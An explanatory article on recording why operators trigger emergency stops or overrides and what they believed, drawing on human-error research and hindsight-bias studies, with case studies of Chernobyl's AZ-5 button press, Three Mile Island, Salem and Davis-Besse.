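# Recording why an emergency stop or override was used, and what the operator believed

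## What a record of an emergency stop has to show

An emergency stop is a deliberate command that stops a system, or a major part of it, because of actual or suspected danger. Nuclear reactors, factory machines and trains have controls for this, and operators may use the same control for a routine shutdown. An override is a human action that replaces, blocks or reverses what an automatic system is doing or advising. For example, a driver may take the wheel from a car's automatic steering, or a doctor may prescribe a drug despite a computer's warning. The word "intervention" covers both emergency stops and overrides.

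Modern equipment usually keeps an event record, an automatic, time-stamped list of signals, switch positions and commands. This is good evidence of what happened to the machine, but it seldom includes why someone intervened or what they thought was happening. Investigators have to infer both, and they do not always succeed. For example, nobody has established why an operator pressed an emergency button at Chernobyl in 1986.

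### One button press

In an invented case, a chemical plant runs a heated vessel overnight. At 03:12:40 a line appears in the event record: "Manual emergency stop, console 2." The feed pumps stop, the valves close and the vessel cools. Nobody is hurt. In the morning a manager asks why it happened.

That request contains four questions: what someone did and when, who did it, what the stop was for, and what the person believed. The event record shows the action and its time to the second. It identifies the console but not the person, and even a login shows only whose account was open. The purpose of the stop is what the person wanted to achieve. Operator belief is whatever the person took to be true about the system and the danger when they acted, whether or not it was true.

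Two operators can stop a vessel for the same purpose but with different beliefs. One might stop it to prevent a fire because the temperature gauge read high and he trusted it. Another might stop it to prevent a fire because she thought the gauge was broken and could no longer tell how hot the vessel was. An engineer who learned only that the operator "wanted to prevent a fire" would not know which of these had happened, or what to repair.

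Suppose the manager learns more about the stop. A maintenance shutdown was scheduled for about 03:15. The temperature reading had climbed for two minutes before the stop. The stop button sits next to the one that silences alarms. A worn relay had sent a false stop signal the month before, and one operator on the shift was in a dispute with the company. The same line in the event record now has six possible explanations.

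| Explanation | What the operator believed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Routine shutdown | There was no danger, and the maintenance slot had come | Stop the vessel on schedule |
| Correct response to danger | The vessel was overheating, and it was | Prevent a fire |
| Mistake | The vessel was overheating, but the gauge was faulty | Prevent a fire |
| Slip | The button under their finger was the alarm silencer | Quiet an alarm |
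| Equipment fault | Nothing relevant, since nobody touched the button | None |
| Harmful act | There was no danger, and a stop would ruin the batch | Damage the company |

Six explanations make fifteen pairs, and five checks, taken in order, separate all of them.

1. Did anyone press the button? Video of the console or a test of the relay separates the equipment fault from the other five.
2. Did the person mean to press that button? An alarm seconds earlier, a cry of surprise or an immediate attempt to restart would point to a slip.
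3. Did the operator think there was danger? Words to a colleague, or a phone call to the fire crew, would separate the correct response and the mistake from the routine shutdown and the harmful act.
4. Was the danger real? Comparing the gauge with a second sensor separates the correct response from the mistake.
5. Did the operator mean harm? A work order, private messages and the steps taken before the stop help to separate the routine shutdown from the harmful act.

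Engineers can settle the first and fourth checks with instruments. The other three depend on what the operator was thinking, and the event record contains only hints of that.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

The terms for these distinctions come largely from two psychologists, James Reason and Donald Norman. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors by intention. If the person had no prior intention to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error was a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, the plan was probably at fault, and the error was a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who applies the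 wrong formula for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake.

The last of Reason's tests is hard to apply to an emergency stop. When an operator trusts a broken gauge and halts the vessel, no fire follows, so the plan worked if judged by results alone. The stop was still a mistake, because it was based on a false belief. A Flight Safety Foundation discussion of Reason's definition of error notes that people sometimes reach a goal for reasons unconnected with their plan. The operator with the broken gauge might stop the vessel on the night a seal was about to fail, and the good outcome would not show whether the belief was sound.

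*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examines roughly 1,000 of them. Several of its types could easily occur in a control room. In a capture error, a familiar routine takes over from a similar but less familiar one. For example, Norman sets out for the fish shop, follows his usual route and arrives home without fish. In a mode error, the person misjudges the state of the equipment. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which a user who typed the word "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. The user meant to make those keystrokes, so a log of keystrokes alone would not reveal the slip.

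Of the slips he collected himself, Norman analysed only those that the person or an observer had written down immediately. He also tried to learn what the person had been thinking and how they discovered the slip. He thought he could not classify a slip properly without a precise account of this kind.

A deliberate violation, in Reason's usage, is a knowing departure from a procedure meant to keep a hazardous system safe, whether or not the person intends harm. If the plant's rules reserve the emergency button for emergencies, an operator who uses it for the 03:15 maintenance shutdown to save twenty minutes has committed a violation, and so has the saboteur. The two could have identical event records and the same belief that there was no danger, and differ only in their purpose.

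### Why belief is hard to recover afterwards

Investigators can learn about an operator's purpose and beliefs from three kinds of evidence. An on-the-spot account is what the operator says or enters about their reasons during the event or within moments of it. A later account is given afterwards in a statement or an interview. In a reconstruction, investigators infer purpose and belief from records, physical evidence, testimony and simulation. Later accounts and reconstructions are both weakened because the people involved usually know how things turned out.

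The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of that knowledge in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first experiment, participants read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group was told no outcome, while four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, though only one of the four was true. Participants then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes. In all 24 comparisons, people who had been told an outcome rated it likelier than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For the Gurkha war, people told no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while people told that the British had won gave it 57.2%.

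Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Readers rated the relevance of the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, while those given no outcome rated it 4.28. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a vessel caught fire may pick out one warning light from a crowded panel.

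In the second experiment Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points. The third experiment is the closest to an investigator's job. Another 94 students estimated how other people who had not known the outcome would have answered, and those who knew an outcome shifted their estimates towards it by 8.7 points. Operators who recall their own thinking face a related problem. Fischhoff and a colleague had asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, when people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

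FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of repeated studies, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failures. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no difference between the groups, though an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, may not be independent of Seda and colleagues' study, since both added a test of depressive symptoms and reported their results in almost the same sentence.

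The size of the effect in this task is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for hindsight bias does not rest on this task alone. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. If so, telling investigators to be careful will achieve little, and a note of what the operator believed, made before anyone knew the outcome, will be very useful.

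A second doubt is that the operator's own explanation may be wrong even if it is honest. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe what caused their behaviour and offer a plausible cause instead. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

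In another study, researchers varied five details of a job application, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced them. For ratings of intelligence, their reports matched the real influences closely, with a correlation of 0.94. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so participants showed no insight into what had influenced them. People who had never seen the application guessed the influences about as accurately as the participants did. The result is uncertain, because critics who reanalysed the same data found signs that participants did have some access to their own reasons.

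Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that accuracy depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can report whatever they were paying attention to, as long as it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it from long-term memory. They noted that many of the questions in the 1977 review encouraged guessing, because participants could answer without recalling what they had thought, or had to compare themselves with people in conditions they had never experienced. The questions also often came too late. Reports made during a task were much more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

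The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were attending to and what they intended, and they name delay as perhaps the chief threat to accuracy. An operator's report that they saw the temperature climbing and meant to cut the feed is therefore fairly reliable, but their explanation of why that gauge seemed more convincing than the one beside it is much less so.

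Even a prompt account will have gaps. Ericsson and Simon found that highly practised actions leave little in memory except their result, that people under heavy mental load tend to stop talking, and that a shift of attention can erase the contents of short-term memory within seconds. A trained operator in an emergency may face all three conditions at once. An operator whose note leaves out the pressure reading may still have taken it into account. These findings come from studies of puzzles, word lists and shop displays, so how well they apply to a control-room emergency is partly a matter of judgment. Later questioning can fill some gaps, but the interviewer's method, including the order in which a witness sees the evidence, can affect the answers.

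### Finding causes and finding fault

Safety investigators read records of interventions to find causes and prevent a recurrence. Courts, employers and regulators may also need the records to decide whether someone was at fault and should face a penalty. Both groups need to know what the operator believed.

A safety investigator treats an operator's false belief as a finding about the workplace, and asks what made it plausible and whether another operator would have shared it. The operator's name matters little. The investigator also tends to work backwards in time, an approach supported by Reason (1990) in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*. He argued that several major accidents originated mainly in human failures long before anyone could recognise an emergency, and that many factors had to combine, none of them sufficient alone. On this view,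 a worn relay and the position of the stop button deserve as much attention as what the operator did.

Someone deciding on fault first needs the operator's name, then needs to know whether the operator meant to press the button, knew the rule and had reasonable grounds for what they believed. Hindsight is a particular problem because a danger that seems obvious afterwards makes an honest belief look careless. In his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason writes that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a terrible result was caused by an equally terrible blunder, when the cause may have been an ordinary slip. Fischhoff called it unfair and self-defeating to harshly criticize people who err in fallible systems without also improving the system.

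Questions of fault are still legitimate. Reason himself accepts that some errors are egregious and negligent, and investigators cannot distinguish sabotage from clumsiness without asking about intent. A good record can also clear an operator by showing that a belief that turned out to be false was reasonable at the time.

Using the same record for safety and discipline can discourage operators from admitting mistakes. Suppose the operator writes, a few minutes after the stop, "Reached for the alarm silencer and hit stop." A safety engineer can use this as a reason to move the button, but in a disciplinary hearing it is an admission. An operator who expects the hearing has a motive to write "Stopped on high temperature" instead. The climbing temperature in the event record would support that account, and the button would not be moved.

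## Chernobyl, 1986: an emergency button pressed for a reason never established

Early on 26 April 1986, staff at unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing the electricity supply to the reactor's cooling pumps. About 36 seconds into the test, someone pressed the emergency stop button. A few seconds later the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The event record gives the time of the press to within about a second, but investigators have never established why the button was pressed.

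Most of the evidence is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, a report by INSAG, the group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on nuclear safety. In 1986 the group had relied on an account from Soviet officials that blamed the plant's staff almost entirely. INSAG-7 revised the group's conclusions and reprinted two Soviet reports from 1991. A commission chaired by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg wrote one for the Soviet nuclear regulator. A working group under Armen Abagyan, which included the heads of two institutes responsible for the reactor's design, wrote the other.

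### What the button did

The button was called AZ-5 in Russian and EPS-5 in the English translation. Pressing it sent control rods down into the reactor core. The rods contained material that absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear chain reaction going, so inserting them should have reduced the power.

The AZ-5 button was also a routine control, so pressing it did not prove that the operator saw any danger. Under Chernobyl's procedure for a planned shutdown, operators were to lower the reactor to 160 megawatts of heat, then finish with either the automatic power control or AZ-5.

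Most of the rods had a design flaw. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, its absorbing part reduced the power at the top of the core, but the graphite pushed water out of the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up. The core was 7 metres high, and the reactions in its upper and lower halves were running almost independently that night, so a fall in power at the top did not reliably cancel a rise at the bottom. The rods also took 18 seconds to fully enter the core.

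The flaw was most dangerous when operators had raised nearly all the rods, as they had by the time of the test. At 00:28 the power had fallen unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts. Xenon, a by-product of the reaction that absorbs neutrons, was building up, and the operators withdrew rods to offset it and raise the power to 200 megawatts. Calculations after the accident put the remaining margin at the equivalent of eight inserted rods, when the rules required at least 15. Shteynberg's commission cited research showing that with a margin of seven, the descending rods would speed up the reaction overall for the first eight seconds. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in this reactor boiling raised the power further, and the extra power boiled more water.

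The designers had known about the rod problem since start-up tests in late 1983, some of them at Chernobyl unit 4. In 1984 they wrote to the plants about a planned limit on raising the rods, but they never imposed it, and nobody explained to the operators that the emergency stop might fail. Whatever the purpose, the person who pressed AZ-5 almost certainly believed, wrongly, that it would shut the reactor down.

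### The last minute

The main entries in the event record, as Shteynberg's commission compiled them, are these:

| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 01:23:04 | Valves cut off steam to the turbine, and the four cooling pumps that it powers begin to slow |
| 01:23:10 | Someone presses a temporary button, installed for the test, that simulates an accident signal |
| 01:23:40 | AZ-5 signal; the rods start to move down (01:23:39 on the teletype) |
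| 01:23:43 | Alarms for a fast rise in power and for high power, now above 530 megawatts |
| 01:23:47 | Flow drops by 40% in the four pumps outside the test, and steam pressure rises sharply |
| 01:23:49 | Alarm for pressure around the core, a sign of a burst fuel channel; the rod drives lose power |

One or two people pressed two buttons within half a minute. The purpose of the first press is clear, because the test's planners had installed that button to start a backup generator and had decided in advance when to use it. The second was the emergency button, AZ-5, and the investigators cited no instruction to press it at that moment.

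### What the recorders could show

The plant had several kinds of recorder, but none was designed for an event this fast. The built-in chart recorders moved their paper at no more than 240 millimetres an hour, so the 36 seconds between the start of the test and the button press took up at most 2.4 millimetres. The central computer, SKALA, recalculated the main reactor values only about every five minutes.

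SKALA also ran a diagnostic program called DREG, which produced the most detailed record. DREG scanned several hundred signals and could read some of them in under a second. But it had one of the lowest priorities on the computer, so the exact time of each sample was uncertain. Restarts of SKALA interrupted DREG three times in the last hour, for about 18 minutes in all. The last gap ended at 01:18:49, so DREG was running when the AZ-5 signal arrived. But it did not record the reactor's power, and it tracked the positions of only nine of the 211 rods.

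Engineers had also installed an oscillograph to follow the electrical side of the test. It was accurate, but nobody had synchronised it with the computer. Investigators later matched the two records using events that appeared in both, chiefly the closing of the turbine valves and the AZ-5 signal, so the button press helped them date the events around it.

The AZ-5 signal alone did not show that a person had acted, since some automatic protection systems could also trigger an AZ-5 shutdown. Investigators therefore needed testimony to establish that someone had pressed the button. The chronology by Abagyan's group lists an AZ-5 signal at 01:23:40 and cites the staff's explanatory notes as its source for the button press.

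The closest thing to an on-the-spot account is a handwritten entry in the reactor control engineer's log for 01:24. It records severe shocks, that the rods had stopped before reaching their lower limit, and that the power switch for the rods' clutches was off, but it gives no reason for pressing the button. The operators did record more than events in these logs. An entry for 00:28 lists the engineer's steps as he tried to bring the automatic power regulators back into service. The previous day, someone had time to write down a belief, warning that the computer's calculation of the rod margin was unreliable. The 01:24 entry came about 20 seconds after the button was pressed, when the reactor was already breaking apart.

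Abagyan's group also had tape recordings of the staff's telephone calls. The recordings and written notes added nothing essential to the instrument data, and the group found some of the staff's accounts of the sequence of events highly inaccurate.

### Rival accounts of the purpose

The Soviet report to the IAEA in August 1986 suggested that rising power might have prompted the staff to press AZ-5. By this account, the slowing pumps sent less water through the core, more of it turned to steam, and the power rose. Shteynberg's commission objected that the report had no calculations to support this. An American simulation and a 1990 study by the reactor's own design institute had both failed to confirm it.

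Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, gave a different account in a 1995 article for the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. He had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room that night. He wrote that the button was pressed in calm circumstances, only to shut down the reactor when the work was finished. He added that G. Metlenko and A. Kukhar had given evidence supporting this, but he did not quote them.

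Dyatlov's version fits the circumstances, since the reactor was due to close for maintenance and AZ-5 was a normal way to finish a shutdown. But he gave this account later, so memory and hindsight may have distorted it. He had also gone to prison over the accident and wanted to show that the designers were to blame, and a calm shutdown supports that argument better than an emergency does. His account may be accurate, but someone without his stake in the matter would need to confirm it.

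Shteynberg's commission endorsed neither version in 1991. It found that neither the power nor any other reading required anyone to intervene between the start of the test and the pressing of the button, and it "was unable to establish why the button was pressed". The first finding concerns the reactor and leaves open what the operator believed. Pressing the button could still have been a mistaken response to a misread dial or to a brief flicker that a slow recorder missed.

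The reactor's behavior in the last few seconds before the button was pressed is also somewhat uncertain. The commission's evidence that power was steady included a signal from the automatic control system, but that signal ended at 01:23:30, ten seconds before the press. There was no power alarm before 01:23:43, but a small rise might not have triggered one, because the reactor was running at only about 200 megawatts and the alarms responded to much higher power or to a very fast increase. However, Soviet and American calculations agreed that the slowing pumps had only a slight effect, which a short movement of the rods could have offset. The commission also looked for a hidden surge before the press and found none.

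Shteynberg was more definite some 30 years after INSAG-7, when he told Nuclear Engineering International that the operator pressed AZ-5 on the shift supervisor's orders because the tests were complete. He did not say what had convinced him. His commission had studied the operating logs and the evidence from the criminal investigation without reaching that conclusion. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, a summary by the industry's trade body, still describes the reason as not established and also gives Dyatlov's explanation.

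### Who pressed the button

Leonid Toptunov, the engineer at the reactor controls, and Aleksandr Akimov, the shift supervisor, could best have explained why the button was pressed. Both died of radiation sickness in May 1986, within three weeks of the accident, without settling the question.

Accounts differ on whether Toptunov or Akimov pressed AZ-5. Shteynberg's commission named the senior reactor control engineer, which was Toptunov's post, but some later accounts say Akimov pressed it himself. If Toptunov pressed it on Akimov's order, he may simply have meant to carry out the order, and the belief behind the shutdown was Akimov's. Investigators with a record of only who pressed the button would then look for the wrong man's reasons.

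### Why the purpose matters to the cause

Knowing why the operator pressed AZ-5 would help to identify what physically caused the power surge. If the operator pressed it to end a routine test, the reactor was probably steady and the descending rods started the surge. If the operator was reacting to rising power, something else had probably started the surge and the rods made it worse.

A record of why the operator pressed the button, and what they believed, would be evidence about the reactor's state only to the extent that they had good information. At low power, Chernobyl's operators had little. The detectors inside the core did not cover this range properly, and those outside could not show how power was distributed between the top and bottom of the core. The record would not be proof, because an operator who wanted a routine shutdown could have pressed the button just as an unnoticed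 rise in power was beginning, and an operator who feared a surge could have been wrong.

INSAG wrote in the IAEA report that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge. It considered the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", added to the effect of extra steam as the pumps slowed. Dyatlov attacked this view in his Nuclear Engineering International article. If the rods only contributed, he argued, a surge must already have been imminent, and the staff either foresaw it or happened to press the button just before it. No commission had found a cause for such a surge. He believed the emergency stop caused the destruction outright.

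His criticism has merit, but INSAG's position does not quite require the coincidence he describes. The slowing pumps may have produced a little extra steam that would have been harmless if nobody had lowered the rods.

### What investigators settled without knowing the purpose

Investigators could do much of the physical inquiry without knowing the operators' reasons. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific supervisor of the reactor's design, collected 13 explanations that experts had proposed for the accident. For each one, it worked out what the instruments would have recorded if it were true and compared this with the DREG data.

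The list included hydrogen explosions in three different places, a bomb in the cooling pipes, burst pipes, a failed automatic controller, a serious operator error in moving the manual rods, and cavitation, in which steam bubbles in a pump stop it from moving water. Twelve of the 13 contradicted the data, leaving only the effect of the graphite sections on the rods.

Shteynberg's commission described further evidence against some of the rejected explanations. A large leak would have changed the pressure and water levels in the drums that separate steam from water, and later inspections of the building found no damage to the cooling circuit that could have started the accident. The pumps' designers found that the pumps came closest to cavitation at about 01:23:00, some 40 seconds before the surge, and still had a margin then.

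Ruling out 12 of the 13 explanations showed that the rod effect was compatible with the data, but not that it was large enough to destroy the reactor on its own. Abagyan's group compared three computer models, and all of them showed power shifting to the bottom of the core after the rods began to move. The size of the surge varied from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial power, depending on the model. None of the models reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed.

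Dyatlov replied that the clock recorded only whole seconds, so the real interval could have been almost four seconds, and that this removed the conflict. Small uncertainties about the starting conditions also had large effects on the predictions. In one study, varying the initial power distribution by 20% changed the predicted power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its starting value, and the number of fuel assemblies reaching a critical state from five to 40.

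In a 1990 study, the design institute concluded that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that some other factor, such as cavitation or a partial leak, must have been involved. Shteynberg's commission rejected this because the institute could not guarantee that its calculation methods were accurate and reliable. The commission added that nobody had published quantitative proof of another factor in four years. The rod explanation is the best supported, and Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that he had seen no official refutation of it since. But if the design institute were right about a second factor, it would be easier to believe that an operator pressed AZ-5 in response to a real warning.

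Engineers could repair the design without knowing why the button was pressed. INSAG argued that what mattered was that the rod flaw existed and could have caused the accident, whether or not it was the final step. Shteynberg's commission described how a similar accident could have happened without any test. An automatic power reduction from full power could have left the reactor with too few rods inserted about an hour later, and any attempt to shut it down then, by a person or by the automatic system, might have had the same result.

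According to Abagyan's group, engineers replaced the manual control rods at the remaining reactors of this type with ones that left no water beneath the graphite. They also cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate set of 24 emergency rods that could take effect in less than 2.5 seconds.

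## American reactors, 1979 to 1985: Three Mile Island, Salem, Davis-Besse and the reporting rules

The operators in three American cases survived and could explain their actions, unlike the two men at Chernobyl who could best have explained the use of the AZ-5 button. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing water. In February 1983, an automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at Salem in New Jersey, and nobody noticed the first failure. In June 1985, an operator at Davis-Besse in Ohio pressed the wrong buttons while trying to restore the flow of cooling water. Between the Salem and Davis-Besse events, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued rules on how plants must review and report unplanned shutdowns.

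American engineers call a rapid reactor shutdown a trip or a scram. Either the automatic protection system or an operator can start one.

### Three Mile Island: a system that seemed too full

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

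Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and injected 1,000 gallons of water a minute. A few minutes later the operators overrode them and cut the flow to less than 100. The *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

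The operators wanted to stop the system "going solid", or filling completely with water. A tank called the pressurizer normally holds a cushion of steam above its water, which lets operators control the pressure. Without the steam, pressure is hard to control and can damage pipes and valves. The operators had been trained to keep the water in the pressurizer at a set level, and the water was rising fast.

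The pressurizer level gauge was probably right, but the operators drew the wrong conclusion from it. No instrument showed how much water was in the reactor itself, so they judged the whole system by the level in the pressurizer, the tank with the stuck valve at its top. As pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even as the system as a whole emptied.

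A light on the control panel strengthened the false belief. It went out when the relief valve lost the electric power that held it open, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The unlit light showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

Other readings pointed to a leak. Pressure was falling while the temperature of the cooling water stayed constant, which should have warned the operators. The drain pipe below the relief valve was also hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the commission that the pipe often ran hot because of a small leak, and that he had expected it to take time to cool after the valve opened. His testimony was good evidence of how he had explained the heat to himself, but his memory of the temperature was unreliable. He remembered readings of around 230 degrees Fahrenheit, but the recorded temperature had reached 285.

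The event record was little help to the operators during the accident. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the computer printed them one at a time. According to the President's Commission, the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed, losing some of the information. Even if the printer had kept up, it would have listed the alarms without identifying the leak that linked them.

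The commission learned what the operators had believed mainly by asking them. It took sworn testimony at public hearings and questioned the control-room crew on 30 May 1979, two months after the accident. Edward Frederick, an operator, testified that the rapid rise in the pressurizer's water level made him believe that too much water was going in and that the system would soon be solid, meaning completely full of water.

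Frederick gave this account later, when he knew that the core had been short of water and had a reason to present his belief as sensible. But his explanation matches what the instruments recorded, including the high level and the timing of the cut in flow. The belief also turned out to be disastrously wrong, so he is unlikely to have made it up in hindsight.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor similar to Three Mile Island's, and the operators there also cut back emergency cooling as the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but they had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of its accident in March 1979. That two crews made the same mistake under similar conditions suggests that the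 cause lay largely in the training and the instruments.

Later, at 6:22, someone at Three Mile Island closed a backup valve and ended the leak, but the reason is less clear. Frederick testified at one point that an incoming shift supervisor had suggested it, and at another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Both may be true. The difference matters because a supervisor who had worked out that the relief valve was open, unlike a crew trying one control after another, would also have known that the system needed more water.

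The President's Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, and listed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room among the things that contributed to that action. It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on large breaks in the cooling system rather than small leaks like this one. It could reach these findings because it knew what the operators had believed. The flow record alone would have made cutting off the water to an overheating reactor look inexplicable or reckless.

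### Salem: a manual trip that hid a failure

Just after midnight on 25 February 1983, Salem's first reactor was starting up when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal. Two circuit breakers should have opened and cut the power that held up the control rods, letting the rods fall into the core. Neither breaker opened. The operators saw that the reactor was still running and tripped it by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic signal.

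Engineers call this kind of failure an "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS), meaning that the reactor does not shut down automatically after a foreseeable disturbance. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* warns that such a failure could rupture the reactor's cooling system. The reactor at Salem was not damaged because the power was low and the operators acted quickly.

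The same breakers had failed three days earlier, on 22 February, when the water level also fell too low during a start-up and the protection system sent a trip signal. An operator tripped the reactor by hand "almost coincidentally with the automatic trip", according to a later NRC safety evaluation. The crew took the shutdown as a sign that the protection system had worked, and the plant started up again with two faulty breakers.

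An automatic signal removed the voltage from a small device that was supposed to release the breaker, but the device was sticking. The manual control removed the same voltage and succeeded because it also energised a separate coil, the shunt trip, which forced the breaker open. The operator who tripped the reactor on 22 February had therefore bypassed the fault without knowing it existed.

After the second failure, investigators went back to the plant computer's printout for 22 February, which listed the signals in order. It showed that the breakers had not opened in response to the automatic signal and had opened only with the manual one. Nobody had noticed this before then, because the reactor had shut down and there seemed to be nothing to explain.

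The operator's purpose on 22 February was clear enough, since the plant was in trouble and needed to stop. The most important belief came afterwards, when the crew assumed that the automatic system had also worked. A note such as "tripped by hand on falling level; did not check whether the automatic trip had worked" might have prompted someone to check. But the note would not have shown what the breakers had done, so the plant needed both the operator's account and a careful reading of the event record.

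The NRC responded by checking the plant before it restarted, investigating the two events, and forming a task force to study what they meant for other reactors. The task force published its findings as NUREG-1000. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* lists management problems, including how the plant reviewed trips and how long it took to notify the agency.

### Davis-Besse: the wrong pair of buttons

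On 9 June 1985 the Davis-Besse reactor was running at 90% power with one of its two main feedwater pumps under manual control, because the pump's automatic control had been having problems. NRC's *Complete Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater at a PWR* (1985) describes how a control problem then stopped the other pump. The reactor tripped. A false signal closed the valves on the pipes carrying steam from the steam generators, so the remaining pump, which ran on that steam, stopped too.

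The plant had recently replaced a pressure instrument in use since 1977, and the new one had already set off two similar false alarms, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), an American campaign group. The old instrument had never caused one. The group argued that the event would not have happened if the plant had corrected the problem instead of tolerating it.

With no water coming in, the steam generators, which normally removed the reactor's heat, began to boil dry. An operator saw the level falling and decided to start the auxiliary feedwater pumps by hand. The operator should have pressed the two buttons for low water level, one for each steam generator, but pressed the two for low steam pressure instead.

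Those buttons had nearly the opposite effect. Low pressure in a steam generator can mean that a pipe has burst, so the protection system isolates the generator and sends it no water. The operator pressed both buttons, which cut off both steam generators from the auxiliary water supply. The crew noticed the error within about a minute and reset the system, but some valves then failed to reopen, and both auxiliary pumps had shut down because they were spinning too fast. Operators ran to the equipment and restored the water by hand. *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (NUREG-1154, 1985) is the NRC's full account.

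In its *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event*, the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, attributed the seriousness of the error to design deficiencies in the control system and the pumps, equipment failures, and human-factors problems (a poor fit between the equipment and the people using it). With better equipment, pressing the wrong buttons would have caused a delay of about a minute.

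The error at Davis-Besse was a slip. The operator knew that the steam generators were short of water and chose a sensible response, but carried it out wrongly. The operators at Three Mile Island had made a mistake, because the plan they carried out correctly was based on the false belief that a leaking system was overfull.

The difference probably affected how long each error lasted. A slip produces a result the person did not want, so an attentive crew can notice it quickly, whereas a mistake produces the result the person expected, at least at first. The Three Mile Island crew's error lasted for hours. When they reduced the flow, they saw nothing to suggest that this was wrong, and they explained away the hot drain pipe.

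The event record could not separate these explanations at Davis-Besse. It would have shown a manual signal for low steam pressure in both steam generators whether the operator had made a slip or believed that steam pipes had burst. The quick reset suggests a slip, but the operator could also have believed a pipe had burst and then changed their mind. The investigators had to interview the crew. Rossi, who led the investigating team, sent the interview transcripts to senior NRC officials 47 days after the event (*Transmittal of the Transcripts Concerning the June 9, 1985 Loss of Feedwater*, 1985) and placed them in the agency's public document room, where outsiders could compare the operators' words with the team's conclusions.

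The remedy for a slip was a better layout, clearer labels or a guard on the buttons, whereas a false belief about burst pipes would have required work on the pressure instruments and training.

### Reviewing a trip before restarting

Salem prompted the NRC to require better reviews after a trip. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (Generic Letter 83-28, 1983) went to every company operating, building or planning a reactor. The NRC asked companies with operating reactors or pending licence applications to report within 120 days, under oath, how far they already met the letter's requirements and when they would make any improvements.

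The first of its four areas was post-trip review. Plants had to have procedures and data good enough for staff to understand, before restarting, what had caused an unscheduled shutdown and how the safety equipment had responded. An enclosure called for written criteria for deciding that a restart was safe, qualifications for the reviewers, and a method of comparing what had happened with what should have happened. That comparison would probably have revealed the failure of the Salem breakers on 22 February.

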